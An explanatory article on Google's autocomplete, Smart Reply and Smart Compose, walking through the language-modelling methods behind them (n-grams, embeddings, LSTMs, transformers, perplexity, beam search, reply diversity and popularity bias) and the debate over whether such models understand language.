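# Smart Reply, Google autocomplete and whether statistical language models understand

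## Text prediction and the question of understanding

Text prediction is the task of estimating which words will come next in a text, given the words already there. Google brought it to a mass public through its search engine, which suggests completions while a user types a query, and through Gmail, which proposes short replies to incoming messages and finishes sentences as users write. Systems of the same general kind have since developed into today's large language models. These models also raise the old question of whether a system that predicts words well enough thereby understands any of them.

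### The products

Search autocomplete is the oldest of these features. Gibbs (2004) announced it as Google Suggest in *I've got a suggestion* on 10 December 2004. Gibbs, a Google engineer, had built it in the 20% of working time that the company let employees spend on their own projects. It reached Google's homepage in August 2008 (Yen, 2008). When a user types "san f", Google suggests completions such as "san francisco weather". It takes these from real searches, favouring common and trending ones.

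Smart Reply is an email feature that Google launched in November 2015 in Inbox, a Gmail app it has since closed. Under some incoming messages, the app showed three short replies, such as "Sure, I'll be there", that users could send with a tap. Kannan, Kurach and colleagues (2016), who built the system, reported in *Smart Reply* that it accounted for 10% of all replies Inbox users sent from phones. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, described replying as a "search problem" because their second version of the system looked through a fixed list of approved replies for the ones that best fitted the email.

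Smart Compose followed on 8 May 2018, the day Korosec (2018) reported it in *Google's New 'Smart Compose' Feature Will Use AI to Write Emails*. As the user writes a message, it proposes the next few words after almost every keystroke. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Gmail Smart Compose* that the feature saved users over a billion characters of typing a week.

The 2026 successors to Smart Reply and autocomplete run on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. In January, Google's *Gmail is entering the Gemini era* introduced Suggested Replies, an update to Smart Reply that drafts an answer in the user's style. It also gave all users access to Help Me Write, which can draft a whole email from a short instruction. On 10 November, Google (2026) began extending Help Me Write and automatic summaries of long threads to every adult user of Workspace, its suite for companies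 and schools. TechRepublic's *Google Gives Search Its Biggest AI Overhaul in 25 Years* (2026) described a larger search box, built for long questions, that Google unveiled on 19 May. Google's *A new era for AI Search* billed the box's suggestions as going "beyond autocomplete".

### Assigning probabilities to words

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of words, usually by predicting each word from the ones before it. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's standard textbook (2026), gives the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully". A good model gives "blue" or "clear" a fair probability of coming next and "refrigerator" almost none. Models work on tokens, which may be words, parts of words or punctuation marks, but in the examples here every token is a whole word.

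Predicting one word at a time is enough to score a whole sentence, because of the chain rule of probability:

P(w₁ … wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁ w₂) × … × P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

or, more compactly, P(w₁ … wₙ) = ∏ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). The upright bar means "given". The rule is exact and holds for any sequence; all the difficulty lies in estimating the factors.

The probabilities below are made up for the four-word reply "See you at noon". The third column is for a hypothetical model given only the reply, and the fourth is for one also given the email being answered, "Lunch tomorrow at 12?"

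| Next word | Words before it | Probability without the email | Probability with the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| See | (none) | 0.02 | 0.1 |
| you | See | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| at | See you | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| noon | See you at | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Whole reply (product) | | 0.00004 | 0.016 |

The email makes the reply 400 times as probable. Most of that increase comes from the first and last words, since "at" follows "See you" in many conversations but "noon" fits only some of them. Kannan and colleagues designed the first Smart Reply this way, conditioning the probability of each word on the entire incoming message and the reply so far.

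### Counting words and learning embeddings

The simplest way to estimate the factors is to count. An n-gram is a sequence of n words, and in an n-gram model the probability of the next word depends only on the previous n − 1 words, so with n = 2 it depends on a single word. Jurafsky and Martin take an example from 9,332 sentences that people put to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley, California. The word "i" occurs 2,533 times there and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 827/2,533, or about 0.33. Multiplying such fractions gives "I want English food" a probability of 0.000031.

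A pure counting model gives a probability of zero to any sentence containing a sequence it has never seen. In the same collection, "to" appears 2,417 times but never before "want", so the model gives "I used to want Chinese food" a probability of zero, although nothing is wrong with the sentence. More text helps less than one might expect, because the number of possible sequences grows so quickly with their length. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, calculated that a full table for ten-word sequences over a vocabulary of 100,000 words would need about 10⁵⁰ entries. The usual solution is to fall back on shorter sequences when the longer one is missing. This removes the zeros, but the model still treats every word as an unrelated symbol, so its counts for "cat" don't improve its predictions for "dog".

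Bengio and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network, which is a large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network first swaps each word for its embedding, a list of numbers that stands for the word and that the network learns in training. Their lists had between 30 and 100 numbers each, for a vocabulary of around 17,000 words. The network then joins the embeddings of the last few words into one long list, passes that list through layers of weighted sums, and arrives at a score y for every word in the vocabulary. A final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

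P(word | context) = e^(y of that word) ÷ (sum of e^y over all words)

"A Neural Probabilistic Language Model" gives the example of a training text that contains "The cat is walking in the bedroom" but not "A dog was running in a room". An n-gram model has no count for "dog was running" and has to estimate the second sentence's probability from shorter sequences. The neural network can also use similarities between words. "Cat" and "dog" appear in similar contexts throughout the training text, so training gives them similar embeddings, say (0.9, 0.2) for "cat" and (0.8, 0.3) for "dog", with "Tuesday" far away at (−0.7, 0.6). The same goes for "walking" and "running", and for "the" and "a". The network's input for "A dog was running in a" is therefore close to its input for "The cat is walking in the". Because the network computes a smooth function, meaning that a small change in input makes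 only a small change in output, it gives nearly the same next-word probabilities for both. "Room", which has followed similar phrases elsewhere, gets a high probability even though the sentence is new to the network. Training on one sentence thus raises the probability of many similar sentences.

### Training, LSTMs and transformers

Nobody writes these embeddings by hand. The parameters start out as arbitrary numbers. Training then takes a stretch of real text, feeds the network everything up to some word, and checks what probability it gave to the word that really came next. Suppose the text continues with "noon" and the network gave "noon" 0.04. Calculus shows, for each parameter, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have raised that figure, and the training program shifts every parameter a little in the helpful direction. In symbols,

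θ ← θ + ε × ∂ log P(actual next word | context) / ∂θ

where θ stands for the parameters and ε for a small step size. Next time "noon" might get 0.041. Repeated over millions or billions of words, these small shifts produce the whole behaviour of the network. The embeddings are parameters too, and "cat" and "dog" end up near each other simply because similar shifts improve the predictions around both. At no point does anyone enter the fact that both are animals. For Smart Reply the training text consisted of emails paired with the replies that people had sent to them.

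The network of 2003 handled only a fixed number of preceding words. The first Smart Reply was a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text one token at a time and updates a list of numbers that summarises everything so far. At each step, learned components called gates control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new token to add. A date near the top of a long email can therefore still affect the reply, whereas simpler networks that process text one token at a time tended to lose it.

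When a transformer predicts a token, it computes a weight for each earlier token and draws on them in proportion, instead of relying on a single running summary. This mechanism, called attention, makes the first word of an email as directly available as the last. The large language models of 2026, including Gemini, are transformers with far more parameters than either email system had. They get most of their command of language from learning to predict text, but their developers then train them further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly.

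### Perplexity

Engineers compare language models by their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word. For a text of n words,

perplexity = P(w₁ … wₙ)^(−1/n)

In the lunch example, the model without the email gave the four-word reply a probability of 0.00004, or one in 25,000. Its perplexity on the reply is the fourth root of 25,000, about 12.6. The model with the email gave the reply a probability of 0.016, or one in 62.5, for a perplexity of about 2.8. On average, the first model was about as uncertain of each word as if it were choosing among twelve or thirteen equally likely words, and the second as if it were choosing among three. A perplexity of 1 would mean that the model gave every word in the reply a probability of 1.

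A fair test uses text that the model did not see in training. On unseen replies, Kannan and colleagues measured a perplexity of 17.0 for their LSTM and 31.4 for an n-gram model that used sequences of up to five words. Learned representations thus cut perplexity nearly in half on real email. Chen and colleagues later compared architectures for Smart Compose on one collection of about 8 billion English messages. They reported logarithms of perplexity. If these are natural logarithms, the perplexities were about 30 for an LSTM without access to the subject line or the previous email, about 26 for the same design with that context, and about 22 for a transformer of similar size. The transformer took nearly three times as long to train. These figures cannot be compared with the 17.0 for Smart Reply, because predicting whole emails is a different task from predicting replies.

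A model can also improve its perplexity without becoming more useful, because the score depends on how much probability the model gives to whatever people wrote, including clumsy or rude replies. Kannan and colleagues treated perplexity as a sign of quality, but they separately tested whether the system ranked the right reply near the top.

### The dispute

People on both sides of the argument about understanding can accept all of these numbers. They differ over what the numbers are evidence of.

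One side holds that a system that learns well enough which words go together has some grasp of what they mean. Google's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015), the post that launched Smart Reply, gave an example that makes this view attractive. The network should turn "Are you free tomorrow?" and "Does tomorrow work for you?" into similar lists of numbers despite their different wording, because they call for the same answers. To predict replies well, it has to sort messages by what the sender is asking as well as by phrasing, which looks like at least a part of understanding them. Henderson and colleagues went further and proposed usefulness as the test: "The system shows evidence of understanding when it offers useful responses." They were careful about the inner workings. Considering how emails relate to replies, they wrote that their network would form representations of meaning on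 the assumption that "the best way to predict their relationships is to understand them", which critics dispute.

According to those critics, the system reproduces the traces of other people's understanding. Whoever first wrote "See you at noon" knew what lunch was and meant to turn up, but the network has only that sentence, millions of others like it, and the regularities among them. The Berkeley restaurant counts show how a system can hold such traces without understanding anything. "Want" is followed by "chinese" about six times as often as by "english", which reflects what people in Berkeley liked to eat. Hardly anyone would conclude that the table of counts knows something about food. On this view, a neural network is a much better summary of the same kind of record, but it is still a summary.

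The obvious reply is that the network, unlike a lookup table, handles sentences that nobody has written before, using inner states that group words and messages by their use. Whether that difference matters depends on what understanding requires, and the word can mean an ability, a certain organisation inside the system, or a conscious experience of meaning. People discussing the products rarely separate these senses. Fortune (2026), for example, quoted Google's Barnes as saying that the AI in the new Gmail "understands your writing style". That may mean only that its drafts open and close the way the user's emails usually do, which a critic could accept without conceding that the system understands language.

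## How Smart Reply chose an answer to an email

Google built two versions of Smart Reply. The 2015 version used an LSTM to estimate, word by word, how probable each reply was given the email. The 2017 version turned the email and the reply into two lists of numbers and compared them. Both could show only sentences from a response set, a fixed list of approved short replies, whereas the Gemini features of 2026 generate their own. For the LSTM version, the engineers published how several steps changed the suggestions for one email, "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?", which shows what each of those steps contributed.

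### Deciding whether to suggest anything

In a study of several million emails and their replies, Kannan and colleagues found that about a quarter of replies were no longer than 20 tokens, short enough to be worth suggesting. But many emails need no reply, or need a long one, so every incoming message first went through a triggering model. This was a fairly small neural network that estimated the probability that the user would answer from a phone. Its inputs were the words and two-word phrases in the email and facts about the sender, such as whether they were in the user's address book or the user had answered them before. The rest of the system ran only if the estimate passed a threshold, which happened for about 11% of messages.

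Smart Reply used a triggering model to decide whether to suggest replies to an email at all. An email can be easy to answer without anyone wanting to answer it. A newsletter might contain the line "Where do you want to go today?", for example, but nobody would send a reply. The engineers therefore trained the model on what users had done, with emails answered from a phone as positive examples and unanswered ones as negative examples. Given one email of each kind, the model scored the answered one higher about 85% of the time. A message like "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" should easily score high enough to get suggestions, especially if it comes from a colleague the user often writes to.

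### Scoring a reply word by word

Before the LSTM processed an email, other programs removed greetings, signatures and quoted text, and replaced names and rare words with placeholders. The LSTM then computed P(reply | email) word by word, as in the lunch example above.

The training data contained 238 million messages. Of these, 153 million had no reply and were useful only for training the triggering model. Training adjusted the LSTM to maximise the sum of log P(reply | email) over the remaining pairs of emails and replies, about 85 million in all.

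An LSTM trained like this can also write replies, by choosing one probable word after another. When Kannan and colleagues gave theirs an email from an "Alice" who was free on Tuesday and Wednesday, it produced "I can do Tuesday.", "How about Wednesday?" and "I can do either.", among others. But real replies also include "your the best!", "thanks hon!" and "Leave me alone", and a model that predicts real replies well will give such sentences a fair probability. A list of banned words would not catch them, because every word in "Leave me alone" is harmless. The engineers therefore let the LSTM only rank approved replies in the product.

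### Building the response set

Google's researchers began with the few million most common sentences in the email data, which they could inspect only in anonymised form. They used a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence, to remove modifiers so that variants such as "Thanks for your kind update." and "Thanks for the status update." ended up with the same form.

The engineers next sorted the sentences into clusters by intent, meaning the purpose of a reply, such as thanking, declining or asking about the time. No large collection of replies labelled by intent existed, so they defined about 100 clusters by hand, including "thanks" and "I love you", and gave each an average of three to five example replies. They then used a graph to spread these labels to the remaining sentences. Each reply and each phrase of up to three words was a node, and links connected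 replies to the phrases they contained. "Thanks so much!" would be two links away from the example "Thanks!", through the word they share, and would therefore tend to join the same cluster.

*Graph-powered Machine Learning at Google* (Ravi, 2016) described a related graph of words that Smart Reply used for emotions. The engineers labelled "laugh" as funny, and the label spread to "ROTFL" through a chain of intermediate words.

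For the replies, the algorithm gave each node i a list Ĉᵢ of probabilities, one per intent, and searched for the lists that made this cost as small as possible:

sᵢ‖Ĉᵢ − Cᵢ‖² + μ₁‖Ĉᵢ − U‖² + μ₂ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ‖Ĉᵢ − Ĉⱼ‖²

The term with sᵢ applies only to the hand-labelled examples and keeps them close to their given label Cᵢ. The term with U, which stands for equal probability on every intent, leaves a reply undecided when there is little evidence about it. The final sum pushes linked nodes toward similar labels, more strongly when the weight wᵢⱼ is larger. After five rounds, the program fixed the labels it had, picked 100 unlabelled replies as possible starts of new clusters, and ran again. It repeated this until the clusters stopped changing. Human raters then judged whether the top members of each cluster belonged there.

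People had a large part in sorting the replies by meaning, both in choosing the first intents and in checking the results. The LSTM was not involved in this sorting, which matters for the argument about understanding because the sorting produces most of the variety a user sees in the three suggestions.

### Searching the list

Scoring every approved reply with the LSTM would have been too slow, so Kannan and colleagues arranged the approved replies in a prefix tree, where replies that start the same way share a branch. For example, "Yes, I can." and "Yes, I'll be there." share a branch up to "Yes, I". A beam search works down the tree one token at a time. At each step, it extends each partial reply with the tokens that can follow it in the tree, multiplies in the LSTM's probability for each token, and keeps only the best few results. The amount of computation depends on the number of partial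 replies kept and the length of the replies, both typically between 10 and 30, and not on the number of approved replies.

Beam search can miss the best reply. Suppose the LSTM gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 as the first word, "Sure" 0.2 and "What" 0.1, and the search keeps only two partial replies, so it drops "What". If "time?" is almost certain to follow "What", then "What time?" has a probability of nearly 0.1. That may be more than any single reply beginning with "Yes", because the 0.3 is divided among many replies. This was a small problem in practice. The search found the same best reply as scoring every reply on the list 93% of the time when it kept 16 partial replies, and 99% of the time when it kept 128.

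### "I love you"

An early prototype often suggested "I love you" in reply to "seemingly anything", according to Google's launch post. The engineers concluded that the network was doing what they had trained it to do. "Thanks", "Sounds good" and "I love you" are all very common in email, so they are safe guesses when a message gives few clues to the right reply. The news site 9to5Google reported that, during testing, the algorithm had also identified "Sent from my iPhone" as a popular response. The engineers fixed that before release.

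Other conversation models of the time did the same thing with different phrases. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) trained an LSTM on film subtitles and asked it "How old are you?" Its top answer was "I don't know," well ahead of "Twenty-five." This is partly because people often say "I don't know." *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) adds that dull replies resemble one another more than interesting ones do.

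If a hundred people answered the same email about a job interview, ten might write "Thanks for asking!" while the other ninety each wrote something more specific in different words. The generic reply would have a probability of 0.1 and each specific one 0.01. A perfectly accurate model would therefore rank "Thanks for asking!" first, even though nine in ten people wrote something more specific. The problem comes from choosing the single most probable wording, since the estimates themselves are correct.

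Google's remedy was to divide a reply's likelihood by some measure of how common the reply is in general. Kannan and colleagues describe this step only as "light normalization", but Li and colleagues spelled out a correction of the same kind:

score = log P(reply | message) − λ log P(reply)

Here P(reply) is the reply's probability when the message is unknown, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A reply now scores well if the message makes it much more likely than usual. On Twitter conversations, this penalty raised the share of distinct two-word sequences in the output from 10.7% to 17.5%. But Li and colleagues' model composed its replies freely, and the penalty also lowered the scores of fluent sentences, because they are probable. The model sometimes wrote ungrammatical replies as a result, so they had to restrict the penalty to the first few words. Smart Reply ran less risk of ungrammatical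 replies because every candidate was an approved sentence.

The table gives the LSTM's ten top replies to "Can you join tomorrow's meeting?" and where each stood after the penalty.

| Reply | Rank before the penalty | Rank after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, I'll be there. | 1 | 4 |
| Yes, I will be there. | 2 | 10 |
| I'll be there. | 3 | below 10 |
| Yes, I can. | 4 | 2 |
| What time? | 5 | below 10 |
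| I'll be there! | 6 | below 10 |
| I will be there. | 7 | below 10 |
| Sure, I'll be there. | 8 | 1 |
| Yes, I can be there. | 9 | 3 |
| Yes! | 10 | below 10 |

The penalty on generic replies removed "Yes!", which fits thousands of emails, from the top ten, as intended. It also removed "What time?", although many people would find that a useful question here. Five similar replies entered the list, including "Sure, I can be there." and "Yeah, I can." The list was now a little more specific, but every reply on it meant yes.

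### Picking three suggestions

The prototype could offer a user "How about tomorrow?", "Wanna get together tomorrow?" and "I suggest we meet tomorrow." side by side. To prevent this, the released system went down the ranked list and skipped any reply with the same intent as one it had already chosen. For the meeting email, it chose "Sure, I'll be there." and then "Yes, I can." These hardly differ as answers to this question, but they evidently belonged to different clusters.

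The system also replaced the third suggestion with a negative reply if the top two included a clear yes and none of the top three was a no. It found the negative reply by running the LSTM again with the search limited to negative replies. For this email, the best was "Sorry, I won't be able to make it tomorrow." An equivalent rule supplied a positive reply when all the others were negative.

Kannan and colleagues needed this rule because the LSTM generally gave refusals low scores. They suspected that people say yes more often than no, and usually decline in less direct words than "I can't make it". But they thought users should have a real choice. For this email, the engineers' rule produced the most noticeable difference among the three suggestions, and the network chose the wording of the refusal.

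When the engineers switched off the diversity step and showed the three top-scoring replies, users clicked on suggestions about 7.5% less often. The third position, where the system usually put the contrasting reply, accounted for 20% of the suggestions people used.

### What the ranking test measured

The perplexities in the previous section measured how well models predicted single words. Kannan and colleagues also tested how well each method chose whole replies. They took emails whose real reply was in the response set and checked how high each method ranked that reply. A method's mean reciprocal rank is its average score over these emails, where it scores 1 for ranking the real reply first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third, and so on.

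| Method | Real reply in the top ten | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.06% | 0.0004 |
| Most frequent replies first | 32.1% | 0.155 |
| Network given the email's words without their order | 34.5% | 0.197 |
| Smart Reply's LSTM | 48.3% | 0.267 |

The frequency method ranks replies by how common they are and uses the same ranking for every email. Without any information about the message, it put the real reply in its top ten about two-thirds as often as the LSTM did. Email replies are so repetitive that a fitting suggestion is, on its own, weak evidence that the system extracted anything from the email. The LSTM's higher mean reciprocal rank, 0.267 compared with 0.155 for the frequency method, is stronger evidence because it could not have achieved that improvement without using the message.

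The test is biased toward the frequency method because it left out emails with unusual replies. It also counts a reply as wrong if only its wording differs from the real one, so "Yes, I will be there." is a miss when the user wrote "Yes, I'll be there." Kannan and colleagues mention two possible explanations for the LSTM's lead over the other network. The LSTM could use word order, and it could learn from every email with a reply, while the other network could learn only from emails whose reply was on the approved list.

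A list of the most frequent replies would not have worked as a product, because it would have shown the same three replies under every message. Smart Reply made about 12,900 different suggestions a day from 376 clusters, and people used 4,115 of those suggestions, from 313 clusters. Its share of the replies that Inbox users sent from phones rose from 10% to about 12% by May 2017.

### Comparing vectors instead

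That later figure comes from *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017), in which Google announced the new version and asked whether its networks might have a coarse "understanding" of email. The practical reason for a new version was that running an LSTM word by word through each email and then through many candidate replies took a lot of computing, even for Google.

Henderson and colleagues removed the word-by-word processing. Their network had an embedding for each of several hundred thousand common n-grams, and it represented a text by adding up the embeddings of the n-grams in it. With only single words, "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would have the same sum. Including two-word sequences makes the sums different, because only one of the sentences contains "dog bit". The sum preserves enough information that, in preliminary experiments, a second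 network given only this sum could reconstruct the original word sequence with a perplexity of around 1.2, which is close to certainty about each word.

The sum for the email then passed through a stack of three layers, called a tower, and the sum for the reply passed through a separate tower. Each tower produced a list of 500 numbers, called a vector. The score S of a reply was the dot product of the two vectors, which is calculated by multiplying the two numbers at each position and adding up the results. If the vectors had only two numbers each, say (2, 1) for the email and (1, 1) for the reply, the score would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3.

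Because a reply's vector does not depend on the email, Google could compute the vectors for the entire response set in advance. When an email arrived, the system only had to run the email tower and search for the stored vectors that had the highest dot products with the email's vector.

### Training on other people's replies

The network also needed wrong answers to learn from. Henderson and colleagues took them from the training data itself. They trained on about 300 million pairs of emails and replies, in small batches, and treated the replies to the other emails in a batch as wrong answers for each email. For a batch of K emails x₁ … x_K with replies y₁ … y_K, training minimised the loss

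J = −(1/K) Σᵢ [ S(xᵢ, yᵢ) − log Σⱼ e^S(xᵢ, yⱼ) ]

The expression in brackets is the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the right reply out of all K. Here is a batch of three with invented scores, where the scores for the right replies are on the diagonal.

| Email | "Sure, I'll be there." | "Yes, I did." | "Thanks!" | Probability of right reply | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
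| Can you join tomorrow's meeting? | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.17 |
| Did you manage to print the document? | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Here are the photos from Saturday. | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | 1.41 |

For the meeting email, the probability is e³ ÷ (e³ + e¹ + e⁰) = 20.1 ÷ 23.8 = 0.84, and the loss is −log 0.84 = 0.17. The average loss for the batch is 0.66. Guessing at random among three replies would give a loss of log 3, or 1.10, so the network does worse than chance on the photos email. Training therefore changes that row the most. It pushes the score of "Thanks!" up with a force of 0.76 and the scores of "Yes, I did." and "Sure, I'll be there." down with forces of 0.67 and 0.09. Each force is the gap between the network's probability and the right one, which is 1 for the real reply and 0 for the others.

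Using two towers reduces the computation this takes. A batch of 50 contains 2,500 combinations of email and reply, but the network has to process only 50 emails and 50 replies before it can compute all the dot products together. Henderson and colleagues also built a joint model, which processed each email and reply together. It could capture more complicated relations between them but needed a separate run for every combination. With batches of 25, the joint model picked the real reply out of 100 candidates 49% of the time and the dot-product model 48%. Doubling the batch size raised the dot-product model's accuracy to 52%, since it had more wrong answers to learn from.

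The system went through several stages before it matched the LSTM. The table compares each stage with the LSTM on how often users clicked a suggestion and how long the system took.

| Stage | Clicks | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model scores every reply | not tested on users | 500% |
| Dot products make a shortlist, joint model ranks it | 67% | 10% |
| Bonus for common replies | 88% | 10% |
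| Better sampling of training data, and features such as the subject line | 104% | 10% |
| Dot products only | 104% | 2% |
| Faster approximate search | 104% | 1% |

The final system achieved 104% of the LSTM's click rate in 1% of the time. It compared the email with compressed versions of the stored vectors. In a separate test, this kind of search found 99.89% of the true top 30 matches and ran more than ten times as fast as an exact search.

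Microsoft used a similar design for Skype, with a list of about 30,000 replies. Vectors also cause a diversity problem, because replies that mean the same thing lie close together and get nearly the same score. Deb, Bailey and Shokouhi (2019), in *Diversifying Reply Suggestions using a Matching-Conditional Variational Autoencoder*, found that almost half of the system's sets of three contained near-duplicates. Merging replies that differed only in details such as punctuation cut the share to 32%, and adding controlled random variation to the vectors cut it to 20%. The top matches for "It's time for me to go to bed." included "Goodnight" and "Wake up", which is on the right subject but makes no sense as an answer. Towle and Zhou (2023), in *End-to-End Autoregressive Retrieval via Bootstrapping for Smart Reply Systems*, dropped the separate diversity step and trained a model to choose the whole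 set of replies together. Over three datasets, its suggestions were 5.1% to 17.9% more relevant than those of the best earlier method.

### Opposite biases

The biggest gain in clicks, from 67% to 88%, came when Henderson and colleagues added a bonus for common replies that did not depend on the email. This is a problem for the idea that useful suggestions are evidence of understanding. Without the bonus, the system's suggestions for "Did you manage to print the document?" were "It's printed.", "I have printed it." and "Yes, all done." With it, they were "Yes, I did.", "Yes, it's done." and "No, I didn't." The LSTM had needed the opposite, a penalty on common replies.

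In training, the wrong answers for each email were the replies to the other emails in its batch. If 5% of all replies are "Thanks!", a batch of 50 will contain about two or three of them, and each counts as a wrong answer for nearly every other email in the batch. "It's printed." almost never turns up as a wrong answer, so training lowers its score much less often.

van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018), in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*, worked out what a network learns from this kind of training if it learns perfectly. Among K candidates, one is the real reply, drawn from P(y | x), and the others are random replies, drawn from P(y). The probability that candidate i is the real one is then proportional to P(yᵢ | x) multiplied by P(yⱼ) for every other candidate j. Dividing through by the product of all the P(y) leaves

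P(candidate i is real) = [P(yᵢ | x) / P(yᵢ)] ÷ Σⱼ [P(yⱼ | x) / P(yⱼ)]

This has the same form as the probability in the loss above, with the ratio P(y | x)/P(y) in place of e^S. The best possible score is therefore the logarithm of that ratio, plus a constant for each email. The LSTM learned P(y | x) itself, because its training maximized the probability it gave to each real reply without comparing that reply with random ones.

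Some invented probabilities for the printing email show what follows.

| Reply | Probability given the email | Probability over all emails | First ÷ second | First ÷ square root of second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes! | 0.05 | 0.01 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Yes, I did. | 0.04 | 0.001 | 40 | 1.26 |
| It's printed. | 0.002 | 0.00001 | 200 | 0.63 |

A perfect LSTM without a penalty would choose "Yes!", and a perfect dot-product model without a bonus would choose "It's printed.", even though people answer this email with "Yes, I did." twenty times as often as that. The last column balances the two, and "Yes, I did." scores highest in it.

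Henderson and colleagues added their bonus after training, using a separate language model to estimate how common each reply was:

final score = S(x, y) + α log P(y)

If S has reached its ideal value, this equals log P(y | x) − (1 − α) log P(y), plus a constant that does not affect the ranking. That is the penalised score of Li and colleagues with λ = 1 − α. If Google's penalty on the LSTM had the same form, the two corrections lead to the same formula, one by subtracting a multiple of log P(y) from the LSTM's score and the other by adding a multiple of log P(y) to S. The last column of the table is the case where α and λ are both one half.

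Recommender systems have the same bias, since popular songs or videos often appear as wrong answers in training. Khrylchenko, Baikalov and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the LogQ Correction*, describe the standard industry remedy, which adjusts the scores for popularity during training. They found that the usual formula leaves some bias because it treats the right answer as a random draw, although that answer is always present.

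Removing the bias completely would have been a mistake, because it would mean setting α to 1, which brings back P(y | x) and its preference for "Yes!". Henderson and colleagues instead tuned α in experiments on live users, so the balance between generic and specific replies depended on what people clicked.

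## How Gmail moved from choosing replies to writing them

Smart Reply could help only with emails that a short, approved sentence would answer. For Smart Compose, in 2018, Google's engineers dropped the set of approved responses and used a network to build suggestions from a vocabulary of 50,000 words, so users saw phrases nobody had checked beforehand. Since 2024, Google has added features in which Gemini writes whole replies, sometimes with details from the user's other emails and files.

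### Completing a sentence

Suppose a colleague writes "Tuesday is great!" in an email with the subject "Tuesday", and the user begins a reply with "I will work on T". Smart Compose suggests "uesday". If the colleague had written "Thursday" in both places, it would suggest "hursday". Chen and colleagues report both suggestions from the version in use. The user typed the same letters both times, so the network must have taken the day from the subject line or the earlier email.

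For each word typed so far, the LSTM receives three lists of 256 numbers joined together: the word's own embedding, the average embedding of the words in the subject line, and the average embedding of the words in the previous email. The network also receives the date, the time and the user's locale, a setting for language and region. The date helps it suggest "Happy Thanksgiving" at the right time of year, and the locale helps it choose between "behavior" and "behaviour".

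When the user has typed only "T", the system considers only words that begin with T. A beam search then builds the rest of the suggestion, stopping at the end of a sentence or at a maximum length. The engineers could also make the search discard offensive words.

Averaging is fast, but like adding up single-word embeddings, it ignores word order. The network receives the same numbers for "Tuesday, not Thursday" and "Thursday, not Tuesday", so training could not teach it which day the sender chose. Chen and colleagues also tested designs that kept the words of the earlier email separate, but these were slower.

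### Deciding when to show a suggestion

Most of the time a user's next words are hard to guess, and a stream of bad guesses would be a nuisance. Smart Compose therefore shows its best suggestion only if a confidence score passes a threshold. The score is the logarithm of the suggestion's probability, adjusted for length. In its usual form, for a suggestion of n words, this is

score = (1/n) × log P(w₁ … wₙ | text so far, context)

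For example, if the four words of "forward to seeing you" had probabilities of 0.98, 0.97, 0.45 and 0.9, the whole suggestion would have a probability of 0.385, lower than a one-word suggestion with a probability of 0.6. But the longer suggestion would score higher, −0.24 against −0.51, because the score is the average log probability per word. A threshold of −0.3 would allow the longer suggestion and block the shorter one. This threshold is equivalent to requiring a perplexity below about 1.35.

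The engineers set the threshold according to how often they wanted suggestions to appear. The threshold filters out wording to which the network assigns a low probability, but it doesn't filter out probable wording that is wrong.

### Speed and the choice of network

A suggestion is useless once the user has typed past it, so Google required the system, which ran at almost every keystroke, to answer at least 90% of requests within 60 milliseconds. *Smart Compose* (Wu, 2018), a Google engineer's account of the launch, gives the target as 100 milliseconds. The first version took hundreds of milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Google reduced the average to tens of milliseconds by running the network on chips it had designed for neural networks.

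Chen and colleagues found that adding the subject line and previous email lowered the smaller LSTM's log perplexity only from 3.39 to 3.26. That figure is an average over many words, including ones that the earlier email hardly helps predict, such as "to" after "forward". The largest transformer that used the same averaging method reached 2.90.

The table compares four networks that all received the averaged context. Chen and colleagues adjusted the thresholds so that each network made suggestions equally often, and counted a suggestion as correct only if it matched word for word what the user had written.

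| Network | Log perplexity | Correct, all suggestions | Correct, five-word suggestions | Time per suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller LSTM | 3.26 | 67.0% | 31.8% | 1× |
| Larger LSTM | 3.13 | 68.3% | 36.2% | 2.2× |
| Smaller transformer | 3.08 | 66.9% | 41.1% | 2.1× |
| Largest transformer | 2.90 | 67.7% | 43.9% | 4.0× |

The largest transformer was clearly the best at predicting text, but the larger LSTM got slightly more suggestions right and took about half as long. Most suggestions are short, and the transformers' advantage appeared mainly in long ones. Chen and colleagues suspected that the transformers improved most in cases where every network's probabilities were low and the threshold would have hidden the suggestion anyway.

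Google launched Smart Compose with an LSTM that used averaged context. A year later, Chen and colleagues still considered averaging the most suitable method for production, but they did not give the exact size of the network in use. A design that processed the earlier email word by word, as translation systems did, had also predicted well, but Wu wrote that it missed the time limit "by orders of magnitude". Smart Compose is therefore a poor guide to what neural networks could do with language in 2018, because Google had better ones that were too slow to use.

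### Learning a user's phrases

One network for all of Gmail cannot know the name of a user's project. Google therefore gave each user a small n-gram model as well, built from word counts in the emails they had sent over the past few months. At each step of the search, the system mixes the two sets of probabilities:

P(word) = α × P_personal(word) + (1 − α) × P_global(word)

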